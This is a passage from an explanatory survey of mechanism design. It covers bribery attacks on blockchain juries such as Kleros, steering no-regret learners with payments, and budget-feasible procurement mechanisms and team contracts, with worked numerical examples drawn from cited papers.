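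Besides larger deposits for close votes and agreements to split the vote, Buterin and others have proposed two defences. The first lets each round of voting decide who deserved a reward in the previous one, so that an attacker would have to promise bribes for all future rounds. Buterin found two weaknesses in this defence. An attacker who openly pays for one future round gives voters a reason to go along in all the rounds before it, and because distant payments count for less, the reserve needed is very large but finite. The second defence is to pay voters in the system's own token, which would lose value if people saw that the vote was corrupt. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* mentions the oracle service UMA as an example. This gives voters a shared reason to resist, but a voter whose own vote is unlikely to change the result still earns more by taking the bribe.

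### What the jurors did

People have tried the bribe, which *Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach* (2024) classes as a theoretical attack. Kleros settles disputes by a vote of jurors drawn at random from people who have staked its token. In a pilot project, jurors decided whether submitted pictures showed a doge, the dog from a popular internet joke. Kleros' *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2* describes seven disputes in which somebody submitted a picture of a cat and used a smart contract to offer jurors the bribe for voting "doge".

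The jurors mostly refused the bribe, casting 32 of 163 votes, or about 20 per cent, for the briber in the rounds where it was certain to apply. In the largest round the cat lost by 98 votes to 24, so the briber owed payment for those 24 votes. In another dispute the cat won a bribed round by 2 votes to 1. A member of the community appealed, and the cat lost the next round, which had no bribe, by 14 votes to 0.

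Kleros calculated that such a low share would be extremely unlikely if holders of half the tokens were willing to take the bribe. The calculation treats every vote as independent, but only 49 addresses had staked tokens, and some jurors voted several times. Of the ten who voted at least twice in these disputes, eight always voted the same way. The evidence is therefore closer to a survey of a few dozen enthusiasts, run by the company whose product was under attack.

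Kleros gives several reasons why jurors may have refused the bribes. Many wanted the project to succeed. The offer was hard to understand, and jurors who did not check the attacker's code had no reason to trust it. Several jurors also said the bribes were too small, so larger ones might have won more votes. As in the refund-bonus experiments, the size of the promise seems to matter more than the theory predicts.

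The court's rules also made the attack harder. Jurors whose votes are upheld in the final round share the stakes lost by those who voted the other way. If M jurors each stand to lose d and all but one take the bribe, the one who refuses can collect (M − 1)d after a successful appeal. The attacker has to promise every juror more than that, so the reserve needed grows roughly with the square of the panel's size, from about 6d for three jurors to 930d for 31. One attacker avoided this by offering a bribe that applied only to the last round. However, until the last possible appeal, jurors could not tell whether their round would be the last.

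Schuh (2026), in *Accord*, proposes a similar court for the Solana blockchain and relies on appeals as the main defence. The panel grows from 3 jurors to 7, 15 and 31 on successive appeals. A briber who has to control every panel must buy a majority of each, 30 seats in all. In Schuh's example, jurors earn a fee of 5 and lose 200 for a wrong vote, so the bribes come to at least 6,150 in a dispute over 2,000.

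That sum deters bribes that the attacker has to pay, but when a bribe falls due only if the attack fails, appeals raise the reserve the attacker needs and leave the cost of a successful attack at zero. Members of the panel of 31 know that it is the last. If 15 of them took the bribe and narrowly lost, each would be owed about 374 to cover the 200 he lost and the reward he gave up. The attacker would need a reserve of about 5,600 for this panel and would get it all back after winning.

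Schuh adds that a corrupt final verdict would destroy the value of the token jurors stake. This would hurt an attacker who had bought the token to get onto the panel, but a briber can avoid the loss by staying outside the panel and paying in another currency.

More recently, Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025), in *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, wrote and evaluated three contracts for bribing Ethereum's validators, whose votes keep the blockchain running. One contract buys votes for the briber's own version of the record, and another auctions off influence over the random numbers that Ethereum uses. The contracts show that a briber and a validator can deal without trusting each other, although the study demonstrates the method and does not document actual attacks.

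The best-known recent case of a distorted vote required no conditional promise. In March 2025, according to Schuh, one participant with about a quarter of the voting power at UMA changed the outcome of a $7 million bet on the prediction market Polymarket. Votes at UMA count in proportion to the tokens held, so a large holder could sway the result directly.

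## Steering players who learn over repeated rounds

Most jurors in the Kleros trial turned down a bribe that should have paid them at least as well as an honest vote, and larger refund bonuses worked better. Real people evidently do not always spot a dominant strategy at once, but they may still find it by trial and error if they play the same game many times. The designer then has to pay in every round, so the cost should be judged by how fast total payments grow with the number of rounds.

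### Regret

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) uses a stag hunt. Two hunters each choose to hunt either a stag, which takes both to catch, or a hare, which one can catch alone.

| | Player 2 picks Stag | Player 2 picks Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks Stag** | 1, 1 | 0, 0.7 |
| **Player 1 picks Hare** | 0.7, 0 | 0.6, 0.6 |

Suppose that over ten rounds Player 2 picks Stag eight times and Hare twice. Player 1 would have earned 8 by always picking Stag and 6.8 by always picking Hare. Instead, he picked Stag in four of the rounds where Player 2 picked Stag and in one of the rounds where Player 2 picked Hare. He picked Hare in the other five, and earned 4 + 0 + 2.8 + 0.6 = 7.4. His *regret* is the total he would have earned with the best fixed strategy minus the total he earned, which is 8 − 7.4 = 0.6, or 0.06 per round.

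A *no-regret learner* is a player whose average regret per round falls to zero or below as the rounds go on, whatever the others do. Many simple learning rules achieve this. In one, multiplicative weights, a player keeps a running score of what each strategy would have earned and plays higher-scoring strategies with higher probability. With two strategies and payoffs between 0 and 1, his total regret after 10,000 rounds is at most about 83.

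Regret can also be negative. If Player 1 had matched Player 2's choice in all ten rounds, he would have earned 9.2 and his regret would have been −1.2.

### Learning the wrong thing

If both hunters pick Hare in every round, each gets 0.6 and would have got nothing by picking Stag alone. Neither has any regret, so two no-regret learners can keep picking Hare forever, although each would get 1 if both picked Stag.

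Where learners end up depends on where they start. Stag is the better choice only if the other player picks it more than two thirds of the time, so two players who each start by choosing it half the time drift towards Hare. In a simulated stag hunt by Zhang and colleagues, learners from three of four marked starting points ended up in the worse equilibrium, and only those who started close to the better equilibrium reached it.

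Learners may also never settle on an equilibrium. In matching pennies, one player learns to show whatever the other has been showing, and the other learns to avoid it, so their play can cycle. The theory of no-regret learning guarantees only that the frequencies of outcomes approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Yorulmaz and Başar add that real players may not come close to any fixed equilibrium in the time that matters to the designer.

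### A small bonus and a large promise

Zhang and colleagues ask whether a designer can lead players who learn over repeated rounds to a chosen equilibrium. The designer watches them play the same game for T rounds, knows the payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1, and knows an upper limit on the players' regret. The designer can add payments in each round but cannot take money away. The goal is that, as T grows, both the share of rounds in which play differs from the target and the average payment per round fall to zero, though the total payment may keep growing.

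In a one-shot game, the payment rule is the same in every round:

1. A player who plays his part in the target gets a small bonus, α.
2. If he plays his part and somebody else does not, he gets a further 1.
3. A player who departs from the target gets nothing.

The payment of 1 is the zero-cost implementation of an equilibrium, which the designer owes only when a player deviates. The designer adds the bonus because a no-regret learner can keep playing a dominated strategy forever if doing so doesn't lower his payoff. Suppose the two bank robbers faced the police commander's offer every week. If one always confessed, the other could stay silent every week without regret, and the commander would have to pay the confessor every time.

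With a bonus of 0.1 in the stag hunt, a hunter who picks Stag gets 1.1 whatever the other does, compared with 0.7 or 0.6 for picking Hare. In any game, a player loses at least α each time he departs from the target instead of playing his part, so if his total regret, including payments, is at most R, he can depart at most R/α times.

This also limits the payments. With two players, each collects the bonus in at most every round and the compensation only when the other strays, so his average payment is at most α + R/(αT). A smaller bonus is cheaper but allows more departures. The bound is lowest when α is the square root of R/T. If regret grows like the square root of T, the guarantees are:

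| Rounds | Bonus | Departures per player, at most | Average payment per player, at most | Total per player, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 3.2% | 0.063 | 63,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.02 | 2,000,000 |

The distance from the target and the average payment both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds, so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds.

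This guarantee covers every one-shot game, but many games are easier to steer. In the stag hunt the target involves no ties, so the designer can drop the bonus. A hunter who picks Hare then loses at least 0.3 each time, so there can be at most 333 departures from the target in 10,000 rounds, and the average payment is at most 0.033 instead of 0.2.

### Why a fixed total is not enough

Zhang and colleagues prove that a designer with a fixed total budget cannot steer every kind of no-regret learner to the target.

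In the stag hunt, suppose both hunters pick Hare whenever neither could gain by switching alone, counting the payments. To get either hunter to switch, the designer must promise more than 0.6 to a hunter who picks Stag while the other picks Hare. The hunters then play exactly that outcome and collect the money. A designer with 60 to spend can afford this fewer than 100 times, and both hunters pick Hare in every later round. Their regret from the paid rounds is a fixed amount, which becomes negligible as the rounds go on, so they remain no-regret learners although they never reach the target.

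These hunters are contrived. Two ordinary learners who were used to hunting stags would carry on without payment, because each would lose 0.3 by switching. The result still means that a designer who knows only that the players have little regret can never be sure that it is safe to stop paying.

### Games with several moves

When players move in turn, a strategy also specifies what a player would do at points that play never reaches. If the designer can observe these full strategies, steering works as well as in one-shot games. The designer pays each player the difference between his payoff and what it would have been if the others had followed the target, plus a bonus and an adjustment that keeps the payment from going below zero. The designer never pays a player more than 3 in any round.

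A designer who sees only the path of play has a harder task. Zhang and colleagues show why with a stag hunt for n hunters. The game starts in one of n + 1 equally likely cases. In n of them, a single hunter hunts alone and gets 0.5 for Hare and nothing for Stag. In the remaining case, all n hunters choose in turn, beginning with a random hunter. If anyone picks Hare, the hunt ends and everyone gets nothing. If all pick Stag, each gets 1. Hunters cannot tell which case they are in when they choose.

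Everybody picking Stag and everybody picking Hare are both equilibria. Suppose everybody picks Hare, and the designer wants one hunter to switch. If the designer pays him for picking Stag when he is alone, the payments never end, because lone hunters also pick Stag at the target, where everybody picks Stag. The only other event that distinguishes him is when he goes first in the group, picks Stag, and sees the next hunter pick Hare. This happens once in n(n + 1) rounds, while picking Stag lowers his average payoff by 0.5/(n + 1) per round, so the payment must be at least n/2. With 100 hunters that is 50, although nobody can earn more than 1 in the game itself.

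No fixed cap on the payment in a single round can therefore be enough for all such games, so Zhang and colleagues let the cap grow with the number of rounds. If everyone on the path followed the target, each player gets a small bonus. If somebody strayed, the players who followed the target get large compensation. These payments cannot make the target strategies dominant, and the proof has to deal with what they call a chicken-and-egg problem, in which each player has a reason to follow the target only once the others mostly do.

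| Game | What the designer sees | Average payment, in proportion to | Largest payment in one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | All actions | T^(−1/4) | Constant |
| Several moves | Full strategies | T^(−1/4) | Constant |
| Several moves | Only the path played | T^(−1/8) | Grows like T^(1/8) |

At the rate in the last row, the designer needs 256 times as many rounds to halve the average payment.

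The path-only rule performed better in simulations than these guarantees. Zhang and colleagues tested it on three-player Kuhn poker, a smuggling game, a tiny version of Battleship and a contest between two drivers for passengers. The players got no payments for the first ten rounds. In most cases, a fixed compensation of 8 or less then brought them to the exact equilibrium after finitely many rounds. Larger compensation worked faster but cost more.

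Payments alone cannot steer players to a target that involves randomised play unless the payments stay large. Suppose two players each get 1 if they choose the same action and −1 if they do not, and the designer wants them to choose at random. Learners who play a definite equilibrium whenever there is one will always coordinate without those large payments. The designer can instead give each player private recommendations and make following them the target, so that the same payment rules apply. The designer can also work out the best equilibrium while steering towards it, at the slower rate of T^(−1/6) if players' full strategies are visible.

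### Finding out what the players want

A designer who does not know the payoffs cannot tell which outcomes are equilibria. The designer also cannot find out how much a learner prefers one strategy by raising the payment for another until he switches, because learners respond to everything that has happened so far. The hunter with a regret of −1.2 could choose badly for a few rounds without his regret rising above zero, so the designer would learn nothing from his choices in those rounds.

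In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) have the designer play against the learner to find out how much more he values one option than another. With one player, the designer lowers the payment for the option the player has just chosen and raises the payments for the others, keeping the sum fixed. Suppose two options are worth 0.8 and 0.2 to the player, and both payments start at 1. The average payments approach 0.7 and 1.3, which make each option worth 1.5 in total. The difference between these payments, 0.6, equals the difference in value between the options.

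With several players, the designer studies one at a time and pays the others 2 to play a particular combination of strategies. The designer also sends each player a private signal and assumes that players learn separately for each signal, so their earlier experience doesn't distort the result. The number of rounds needed is a power of the number of possible outcomes, divided by the square of the permitted error. Reducing the error to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many rounds.

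The total payment grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Zhang, Chen and colleagues use an example to show that this is unavoidable. In their game, one player can block all the others and earns 1 by doing so. While he blocks, the others get nothing whatever they do, so the designer can't learn from their choices what payoffs they would otherwise face. The designer has to pay him at least 1 for every round in which he doesn't block.

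### Learn, compute, steer

Yorulmaz and Başar combine learning and steering in games with several moves. Their designer knows the rules and which outcomes are desirable, but not the players' payoffs, and sees only the path played. Their procedure has three parts that run in parallel.

To learn the payoffs, the designer tests two payments at a time. Suppose the designer wants to know how much the first hunter in the stag hunt gives up by picking Stag when the second picks Hare. The true amount is 0.6, but the designer knows only that it lies between 0 and 1. The designer pays the second hunter 2 for picking Hare, and offers the first hunter 0.25 for picking Stag in one test and 0.75 in another. If the first hunter picks Stag in at least three quarters of a test's rounds, the payment was roughly enough, and if he does so in at most a quarter, it was too little. Here 0.25 is clearly too little,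 so the designer learns that the true amount is at least 0.20. The test with 0.75 may be inconclusive because 0.75 is close to the true amount. At least one of the two payments is always far enough from the true amount to give a clear result, so the range keeps narrowing.

This takes many rounds. If each hunter's regret in a test is at most the square root of the number of rounds, their formula calls for 9,216 rounds per test. Payments to the second hunter alone could reach almost 37,000 over the two tests, in a game where neither hunter ever earns more than 1 per round. Later tests take longer, because a learner reacts more slowly to smaller differences. This is still an improvement on Zhang, Chen and colleagues, because the number of rounds rises in proportion to the number of outcomes instead of a higher power of it.

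In the computing part, the designer repeatedly raises the probability of recommendations that lead to good outcomes and lowers the probability of those that players would gain by disobeying, according to the current estimates. In the steering part, the designer draws a recommendation and pays by the path-only rule, with a small bonus if everyone obeys and a large compensation for those who obeyed if somebody does not.

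The procedure spends about T^(3/4) of the first T rounds on learning, or 3 per cent of a million rounds. Apart from logarithmic factors, the distance from the target and the shortfall in the designer's result both shrink like T^(−1/4), and the average payment shrinks like T^(−1/8). For two players and a million rounds, the procedure sets the bonus at 0.18 and the compensation at 90. The designer therefore needs large reserves even though the average payment tends to zero.

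Yorulmaz and Başar ran the stag hunt 20 times. The hunters obeyed the recommendations after the first few updates, and from then on the designer owed only the shrinking bonus. The recommendations improved more slowly. They began near fifty-fifty, so the hunters first learned to follow almost random advice, and then moved together towards Stag over tens of thousands of rounds. In ten runs of two-player Kuhn poker, after an unsettled start, the average payment and the distances from the target and from the best result all fell over 50,000 rounds.

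These are easy tests, as Yorulmaz and Başar partly acknowledge. In the stag hunt, the designer's preferred outcome is already an equilibrium in which each hunter would lose by switching. The payment curves cover only the steering rounds, so they leave out the cost of learning the payoffs, which may well be larger. The method also assumes that players start learning from scratch when the designer announces a new context and resume their earlier learning when an old one returns. A programmer could write a learning algorithm that does this, but people are likely to carry their experience from one context to the next. Yorulmaz and Başar list relaxing this assumption as an open problem.

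### Targets that need paying for in every round

*A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) proves that in some games the designer must make constant payments in every round, even if it also gives players well-chosen information. This seems to contradict the results above.

In their game, two players each decide whether to invest, without knowing whether conditions are good or bad. The designer knows the conditions and can send a public signal. Suppose good and bad conditions are equally likely. A lone investor gets 1, and a player who does not invest gets 0. If both invest, each gets 2 in good conditions and −4 in bad ones. The designer wants both to invest in every round.

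When both players invest, each loses 1 per round on average. Signals can make investing look better in some rounds only by making it look worse in others, so the average stays at −1. A player who never invested would have 0, so an investor's regret grows by 1 per round, minus whatever the designer pays him. He can be a no-regret learner only if the designer pays him at least 1 per round on average for as long as the game lasts.

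Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues propose a payment large enough to make investing worthwhile even in bad conditions. Here, that payment must be more than 4 (their printed condition is missing a minus sign). If the signals reveal nothing, a little over 1 is enough. They also suggest letting the players study the designer's signalling rule before the first round, so that they start with better habits. This speeds up convergence by a constant factor, but the payments continue.

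The two results differ because they concern different targets. In both, the players are no-regret learners and the payments are never negative. Zhang and colleagues, and Yorulmaz and Başar, steer players towards outcomes that are already equilibria of some kind. In the investment game, each player would rather stay out if the other invests, so both investing is not an equilibrium. The formula for a single outcome gives a cost of 2 for that game, and with learners the designer must pay it in every round. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, which costs 4 once, would cost about 4,000 over 1,000 rounds.

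*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) makes the same distinction for mean-field games, which model populations so large that each member responds only to the behaviour of the crowd. If the members have no payoffs of their own, the average cost of steering them can approach zero, even though the designer does not initially know how the system works. If they do have payoffs and the target is not an equilibrium, the designer has to keep paying.

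Zhang, Chen and colleagues let the designer decide whether lasting payments are worthwhile, by maximising the value of the outcomes to the designer minus the payments. Suppose Player 1 wants to choose differently from Player 2, who wants to match him. Each picks X or Y, and the designer badly wants to avoid both picking X. The designer recommends each of the other three outcomes a third of the time. A payment is needed only when the designer recommends Y to Player 1 and X to Player 2. Following that recommendation lowers Player 2's payoff by 1, so the designer pays her 1. The payments average a third per round and continue indefinitely.

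The designer has to tie this payment to the recommendation as well as to the actions. If the payment depended on the actions alone, Player 2 would also pick X when told to pick Y, because she would either match Player 1 or collect the payment of 1. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that no scheme with payments based only on actions does as well in this game.

Over T rounds, a designer who starts without knowing the payoffs can come within an amount proportional to T^(−1/4) of the best average result, after payments, that such schemes allow. The designer has to add a margin of at least twice the estimation error to each payment, because the estimated payoffs may be wrong. Knowing the payoffs in advance would let the designer approach the best result sooner but would not improve the long-run result, since some no-regret learners limit even a fully informed designer to the same average.

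### Knowing how the players learn

All these guarantees hold for any no-regret learner, so the designer has to pay enough to steer even the learners that are hardest to move. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that players follow a rule, unknown to the designer, under which their next strategies depend only on their current ones and the rewards they face. The designer infers this rule from the history of play, and trades off the quality of the final outcome against the cost of reaching it.

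In the stag hunt, a designer who knew that both hunters used multiplicative weights could stop paying them once each picked Stag more than two thirds of the time, because their own experience would then lead them to settle on Stag. The total payments would be a fixed sum, which the theorem about budgets rules out only for a designer who has to allow for every no-regret learner. If the designer guessed the rule wrongly and stopped too early, the hunters could drift back to Hare.

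## Fixed budgets when players' costs are private

A designer whose target is not an equilibrium has to pay players to reach it, and may have a fixed budget. Suppose the budget is 10 and the designer wants as many of five players as possible to do equal pieces of work, which cost them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. A player saves his cost by staying idle, so the designer has to pay each worker exactly his cost, by the formula for a single outcome. The four lowest costs add up to 10, so a designer who knows the costs can hire four players.

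Often only the player knows what the work costs them. A designer who pays the same learners over thousands of rounds can work out their payoffs from their behaviour, but one who hires only once has to ask the players, who can lie.

### Why honest answers cost extra

If the designer pays players what they ask for, each has a reason to ask for more than his cost. Roger Myerson's 1981 theorem gives the two conditions that remove this reason. A player who gets the job at one reported cost must also get it at any lower one, and the designer must pay him his *threshold*, the highest cost he could have reported without losing the job.

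The second condition follows from what the designer must pay a player whose cost is just below the threshold. He must receive at least his cost, or he would refuse to work. If a player with a lower cost received less, he would claim the higher cost. The designer therefore has to pay the threshold to every player whose cost is below it.

The thresholds can add up to more than the budget. Suppose the designer has a budget of 10 and selects players from the cheapest up, for as long as their reported costs total no more than 10. This selects the first four. The player whose cost is 1 could have reported 3.99 and still been selected, because he would have pushed out the player whose cost is 4. Each of the four has a threshold of 4, so the designer owes 16.

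*Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (Singer, 2010) gives a more extreme example, in which the VCG auction, the standard way to make honesty a dominant strategy, far exceeds the budget. All the players are equally useful. One has a cost equal to the whole budget, and the rest are very cheap. VCG hires all the cheap players and pays each the most they could have claimed and still been hired, which is almost the whole budget. With n players, the designer therefore pays about n − 1 times the budget.

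### The proportional-share rule

In Singer's solution for equally useful players, the designer hires as many as possible while an equal share of the budget B still covers each one's reported cost. To do this, the designer sorts the players by reported cost and finds the largest k for which the k-th lowest cost is at most B/k.

| k | k-th lowest cost | 10/k | Is the cost at most 10/k? |
|---|---|---|---|
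| 1 | 1 | 10 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 3.33 | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | 2.50 | No |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | No |

The designer hires the first k players and pays each of them B/k or the next player's cost, whichever is lower. Here k is 3 and the next player's cost is 4, so each of the three receives 10/3. The designer spends the whole budget of 10 on three players whose costs total 6, instead of hiring four. The players keep the other 4 because the designer did not know their costs.

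None of the five players can gain by lying about his cost. If one of the three hired players reports a different cost below 10/3, he still gets the job and the same 10/3. If he reports more than 10/3, the rule hires only the other two. The player whose cost is 4 can get the job only by reporting less than 3. He then replaces the player whose cost is 3 and receives 3 for work that costs him 4. The player whose cost is 6 would also receive 3, for work that costs him 6.

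The payment rule has to depend on the next player's cost. If the fourth player's cost were 3.1 and the designer still paid 10/3, the fourth player could report 2.9, take the third player's place and make a profit. Under Singer's rule he would receive only 3, the cost of the player he displaced, which is less than his own cost.

A falling price gives the same result without asking players for their costs. The designer offers everyone 10 and steadily lowers the price. Players drop out when it falls below their cost, and the designer stops as soon as the budget covers everyone who remains. The player whose cost is 6 leaves first, and then the one whose cost is 4. Paying the remaining three would still take almost 12, so the price keeps falling to 10/3. If the fourth player's cost were 3.1 instead of 4, he would stay until the price reached 3.1, and the designer could then stop, because three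 times 3.1 is less than 10.

Singer proves that the rule always hires at least half as many players as a designer who knew the costs could hire. Suppose such a designer could hire ten players, numbered from cheapest to most expensive. Players five to ten together cost no more than B, and player five is the cheapest of these six, so his cost is at most B/6. That is less than B/5, so the rule hires at least five players.

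No rule without randomness can guarantee more than half the value the designer could get if the costs were known. Suppose the budget is 10 and two equally valuable players each report a cost of 5.1. The designer can afford only one and hires the first. If the first player's cost were really 0.1, the designer would still have to pay him at least 5.1, since he could get that much by reporting 5.1. That would leave at most 4.9, too little to hire the second player, although the two costs would total only 5.2.

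There are also few good alternatives to this rule. Singer shows that if a rule ignores players' names, and a player who lowers his reported cost never causes another player to lose his job, the rule can hire k players only if each one's cost is at most B/k.

### When every player is needed

Singer proves that when a project needs every player, no rule can guarantee any fraction of what a fully informed designer would get. Suppose a project needs ten players, each with a cost of 1, and the designer has a budget of 20. To guarantee anything, the designer must hire all ten whenever their reported costs add up to 20 or less, since a designer who knew the costs would have succeeded in those cases. But then any one player could report 11 and still be hired if the other nine reported 1. To keep reports truthful, the designer must pay each player this threshold of 11, for a total of 110.

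The designer could offer each player 2, and the project would go ahead, but only because nobody's cost is above 2. If one player's cost were 3 and the others' 1, the project would fail, although 12 would have been enough to pay for it.

A single indispensable player causes the same problem. Singer imagines a wine buyer who needs one corkscrew to open any of the bottles. The corkscrew's owner can claim the whole budget, which leaves nothing for wine.

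### Players who are worth different amounts

When players differ in usefulness, their values are *additive* if a group is worth the sum of what its members are worth alone. Singer's general rule hires players in order of value per unit of cost, as long as each player's cost is no more than a proportional share of the budget. That share is the budget multiplied by the player's value and divided by the total value hired so far, including the player's own.

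Used alone, this rule can miss a very valuable player. Suppose the budget is 10, player A is worth 100 and costs 10, and player B is worth 1 and costs 0.05. B ranks first because he gives more value per unit of cost. A's share of the budget is then 10 × 100/101 ≈ 9.90, which is less than his cost, so the designer gets a value of 1 instead of 100. Good rules therefore also include the option of spending the money on one outstanding player.

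Researchers compare rules by their *approximation ratio*. A ratio of 3 means that, whatever the values and costs, the designer gets at least a third of what the same budget would buy if all costs were public. If the rule uses a random draw, the guarantee applies to the average. In the example with five players, the designer got three quarters of the best result, a ratio of 4/3, but a rule's approximation ratio has to hold in the worst case. *On the Approximability of Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (2010) calls this loss the "price of being truthful".

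*Optimal Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Additive Valuations* (Gravin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) achieves a ratio of 3 for additive values with a deterministic mechanism and 2 with a randomised one. The designer first discards players one by one, starting with the lowest value per cost, until the value of those who remain is small enough for the budget. A player's report can get him discarded, but as long as he stays in, it does not affect the outcome of this stage. The designer then makes each remaining player a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The offer depends on the players' values and on the value per cost at which the first stage stopped, but not on that player's own report. In the deterministic version, it can also depend on whether the most valuable player has accepted his offer.

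In the randomised version, the designer draws the offer to the most valuable remaining player at random and divides the rest of the budget among the others in proportion to value. In the example with five players, the first stage removes the players with costs of 6 and 4. The designer offers one of the remaining three a random price between 2 and 4 and splits the rest of the budget of 10 equally between the other two, who each receive an offer between 3 and 4.

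The best possible ratio is 2 for randomised rules. Rules without randomness cannot achieve a ratio below 1 + √2, about 2.41, so the ratio of 3 may leave room for improvement. That ratio holds even when the comparison is with a designer who may hire a fraction of a player, and Gravin and colleagues prove that no rule without randomness can do better by that stricter standard. If every player's cost is tiny compared with the budget, the best ratio for both kinds of rule falls to e/(e − 1), about 1.58, because no single player can claim much of the money.

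### When helpers overlap

Players' contributions often overlap. If two surveyors cover some of the same villages, the second adds less than he would alone. Values are *submodular* if a player never adds more to a larger group than to a smaller group contained in it. Additive values are the special case in which a player adds the same amount to any group he joins.

When players' contributions overlap, the proportional-share rule can reward a player for underreporting his cost, because what he adds depends on his place in the order, which depends on his report. Suppose one surveyor covers villages 1 to 4 at a cost of 2, another covers villages 3 to 6 at a cost of 3, and the budget is 12. The first surveyor is placed first and adds four villages, the second adds two, and they receive 8 and 4. If the second surveyor reports a cost of 1, he is placed first and receives 8 instead of 4.

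Singer solves this by finding the highest cost a player could have reported at each place in the order and paying him the largest of these amounts. These payments can exceed the players' proportional shares, but only by a limited factor, so to stay within the budget the rule chooses players as if the budget were about a seventeenth of its actual size. The designer tosses a coin to choose between this rule and offering the entire budget to the most valuable single player. The guaranteed ratio is weak, at about 118, but this was the first proof that a fixed ratio is possible for submodular values.

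Later work lowered the ratio. *Simple and Efficient Budget Feasible Mechanisms for Monotone Submodular Valuations* (2017) achieved 5 with a randomised mechanism, and *Deterministic Budget-Feasible Clock Auctions* (2021) achieved 4.75 with a deterministic one. The second mechanism is a *clock auction*, in which the designer's offers to the players can only fall, as in the falling-price version of Singer's rule. A player can easily see that he should stay while the offer covers his cost and leave when it doesn't. According to *A Competitive Posted-Price Mechanism for Online Budget-Feasible Auctions* (2025), a later clock auction by Han and colleagues improved the ratios to 4.45 without randomness and 4.3 with it.

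These results assume that an extra player never lowers the value of a group. If he can, for instance by getting in the others' way, the guarantees are weaker. *Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Submodular Welfare Maximization in Procurement Auctions* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cuts the best ratio without randomness from 64 to 12 + 4√3, about 18.9. Its clock auction first offers every player the full budget. In each later round, the designer builds new groups and offers each player a price proportional to what he would add to the group so far. These prices get less generous each round.

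| How the players' values combine | Best ratio without randomness | Best ratio with randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 3 | 2 |
| Submodular, extra players never hurt | 4.45 | 4.3 |
| Submodular, extra players can hurt | 18.9 | 11.7 |
| Limit proved for additive values | 2.41 | 2 |

The limits in the last row also apply to the two submodular cases, which include additive values.

If the only restriction is that a group is never worth more than the sum of its parts, the best fast method has a ratio that grows with the number of players n. Neogi, Pashkovich and Swamy (2025) reduced this growth to log log n in *An O(log log n)-approximate budget feasible mechanism for subadditive valuations*. This is so slow that squaring the number of players adds only a constant. A rule with a fixed ratio exists, but as of 2019 nobody had been able to write one down.

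These ratios count only the value the designer gets and give no weight to unspent money. According to *From Welfare to Utility* (2026), a designer who wants to maximise value minus payments cannot have any guarantee without some prior knowledge of the costs. For example, suppose a single seller has an item that is worth 1 to the designer and costs the seller less than 1. If the designer offers 0.9, a seller whose cost is 0.95 refuses, although a deal could have left the designer 0.05. The same can happen at any price below 1, while a price of 1 leaves the designer nothing. A random price does not help, because the seller's cost may be above almost all the prices the designer is likely to draw.

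### Capping the bonuses for hidden effort

In contracts for team projects, the principal usually knows what effort costs but cannot see who makes an effort, so she promises bonuses for success. *Budget-Feasible Contracts* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2025) limits the total of these bonuses. They all fall due if the project succeeds, so the limit applies to the most she might have to pay. Her average payment is lower than the total promised whenever the project can fail.

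In the earlier example with two agents, bonuses totalling 10/3 support an equilibrium in which both work, and getting just one agent to work also takes a bonus of 10/3. A principal with a budget of 3 therefore cannot get either agent to work, while one with 3.34 can get both to work, provided she can count on them to play that equilibrium.

Finding the best affordable team is hard in general, but Feldman and colleagues give fast methods that guarantee a fixed fraction of the best result if the chance of success is submodular in the set of agents who work. If agents' contributions add up, a fast method can come as close to the best result as the principal likes. These guarantees hold whether she wants to maximise her profit, the chance of success or the total gain. The fixed fraction is small, however, because one step of the general proof multiplies the ratio of the best result to the guaranteed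 one by 40. For profit without a budget cap, *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* (Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani, 2026) gives a ratio of 3.287.

*Budget-Feasible Contracts* also shows how much a smaller budget can worsen the outcome. Suppose four agents each add 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each needs a bonus of 25. A budget of 100 pays for all four and makes success certain. A budget of 40 pays for only one, so cutting the budget by 60 per cent reduces the chance of success by 75 per cent.

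If contributions are submodular and the smaller budget can still pay for any one agent alone, cutting the budget from B to b reduces the best chance of success by a factor of at most 2B/b, rounded up to a whole number, minus 1. The factor also never exceeds the number of agents. For a cut from 100 to 40, the first bound is 5 − 1 = 4. Even a very small cut can halve the chance of success. If two agents each need 50, a budget of 100 pays for both, but a budget of 99 pays for only one.

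A cap also makes bad equilibria harder to avoid. Suppose one agent's effort costs 50 and makes success certain, and the principal has exactly 50. Even if she offers it all as a bonus, the agent gains nothing by working, so he may shirk. Without a cap, she could add a cent to make working worthwhile. The cap also often prevents her from doubling the bonuses to limit the loss from bad equilibria.

Feldman, Gal-Tzur and two co-authors found a sharper limit when agents can choose between several kinds of work. *One Action Too Many* (2025) proves that with a budget and submodular contributions, no fast method can guarantee any fraction of the best result. In the paper's example, every agent can either work or shirk, except one, who can do good work, do bad work or shirk. The project almost certainly fails unless he does good work, and the budget is enough to make him do so only if one particular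 half of the other agents also work. With 100 other agents there are about 10²⁹ possible halves, and the principal has no quick way to find the right one from what she can learn about the chances of success.

Fast methods can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best profit when there is no budget or when each agent can do only one kind of work. They can also do so when there is a budget and agents can do several kinds of work, if contributions are *gross substitutes*. This condition is stricter than submodularity and means that raising the price of some kinds of work never makes the principal want less of the others.

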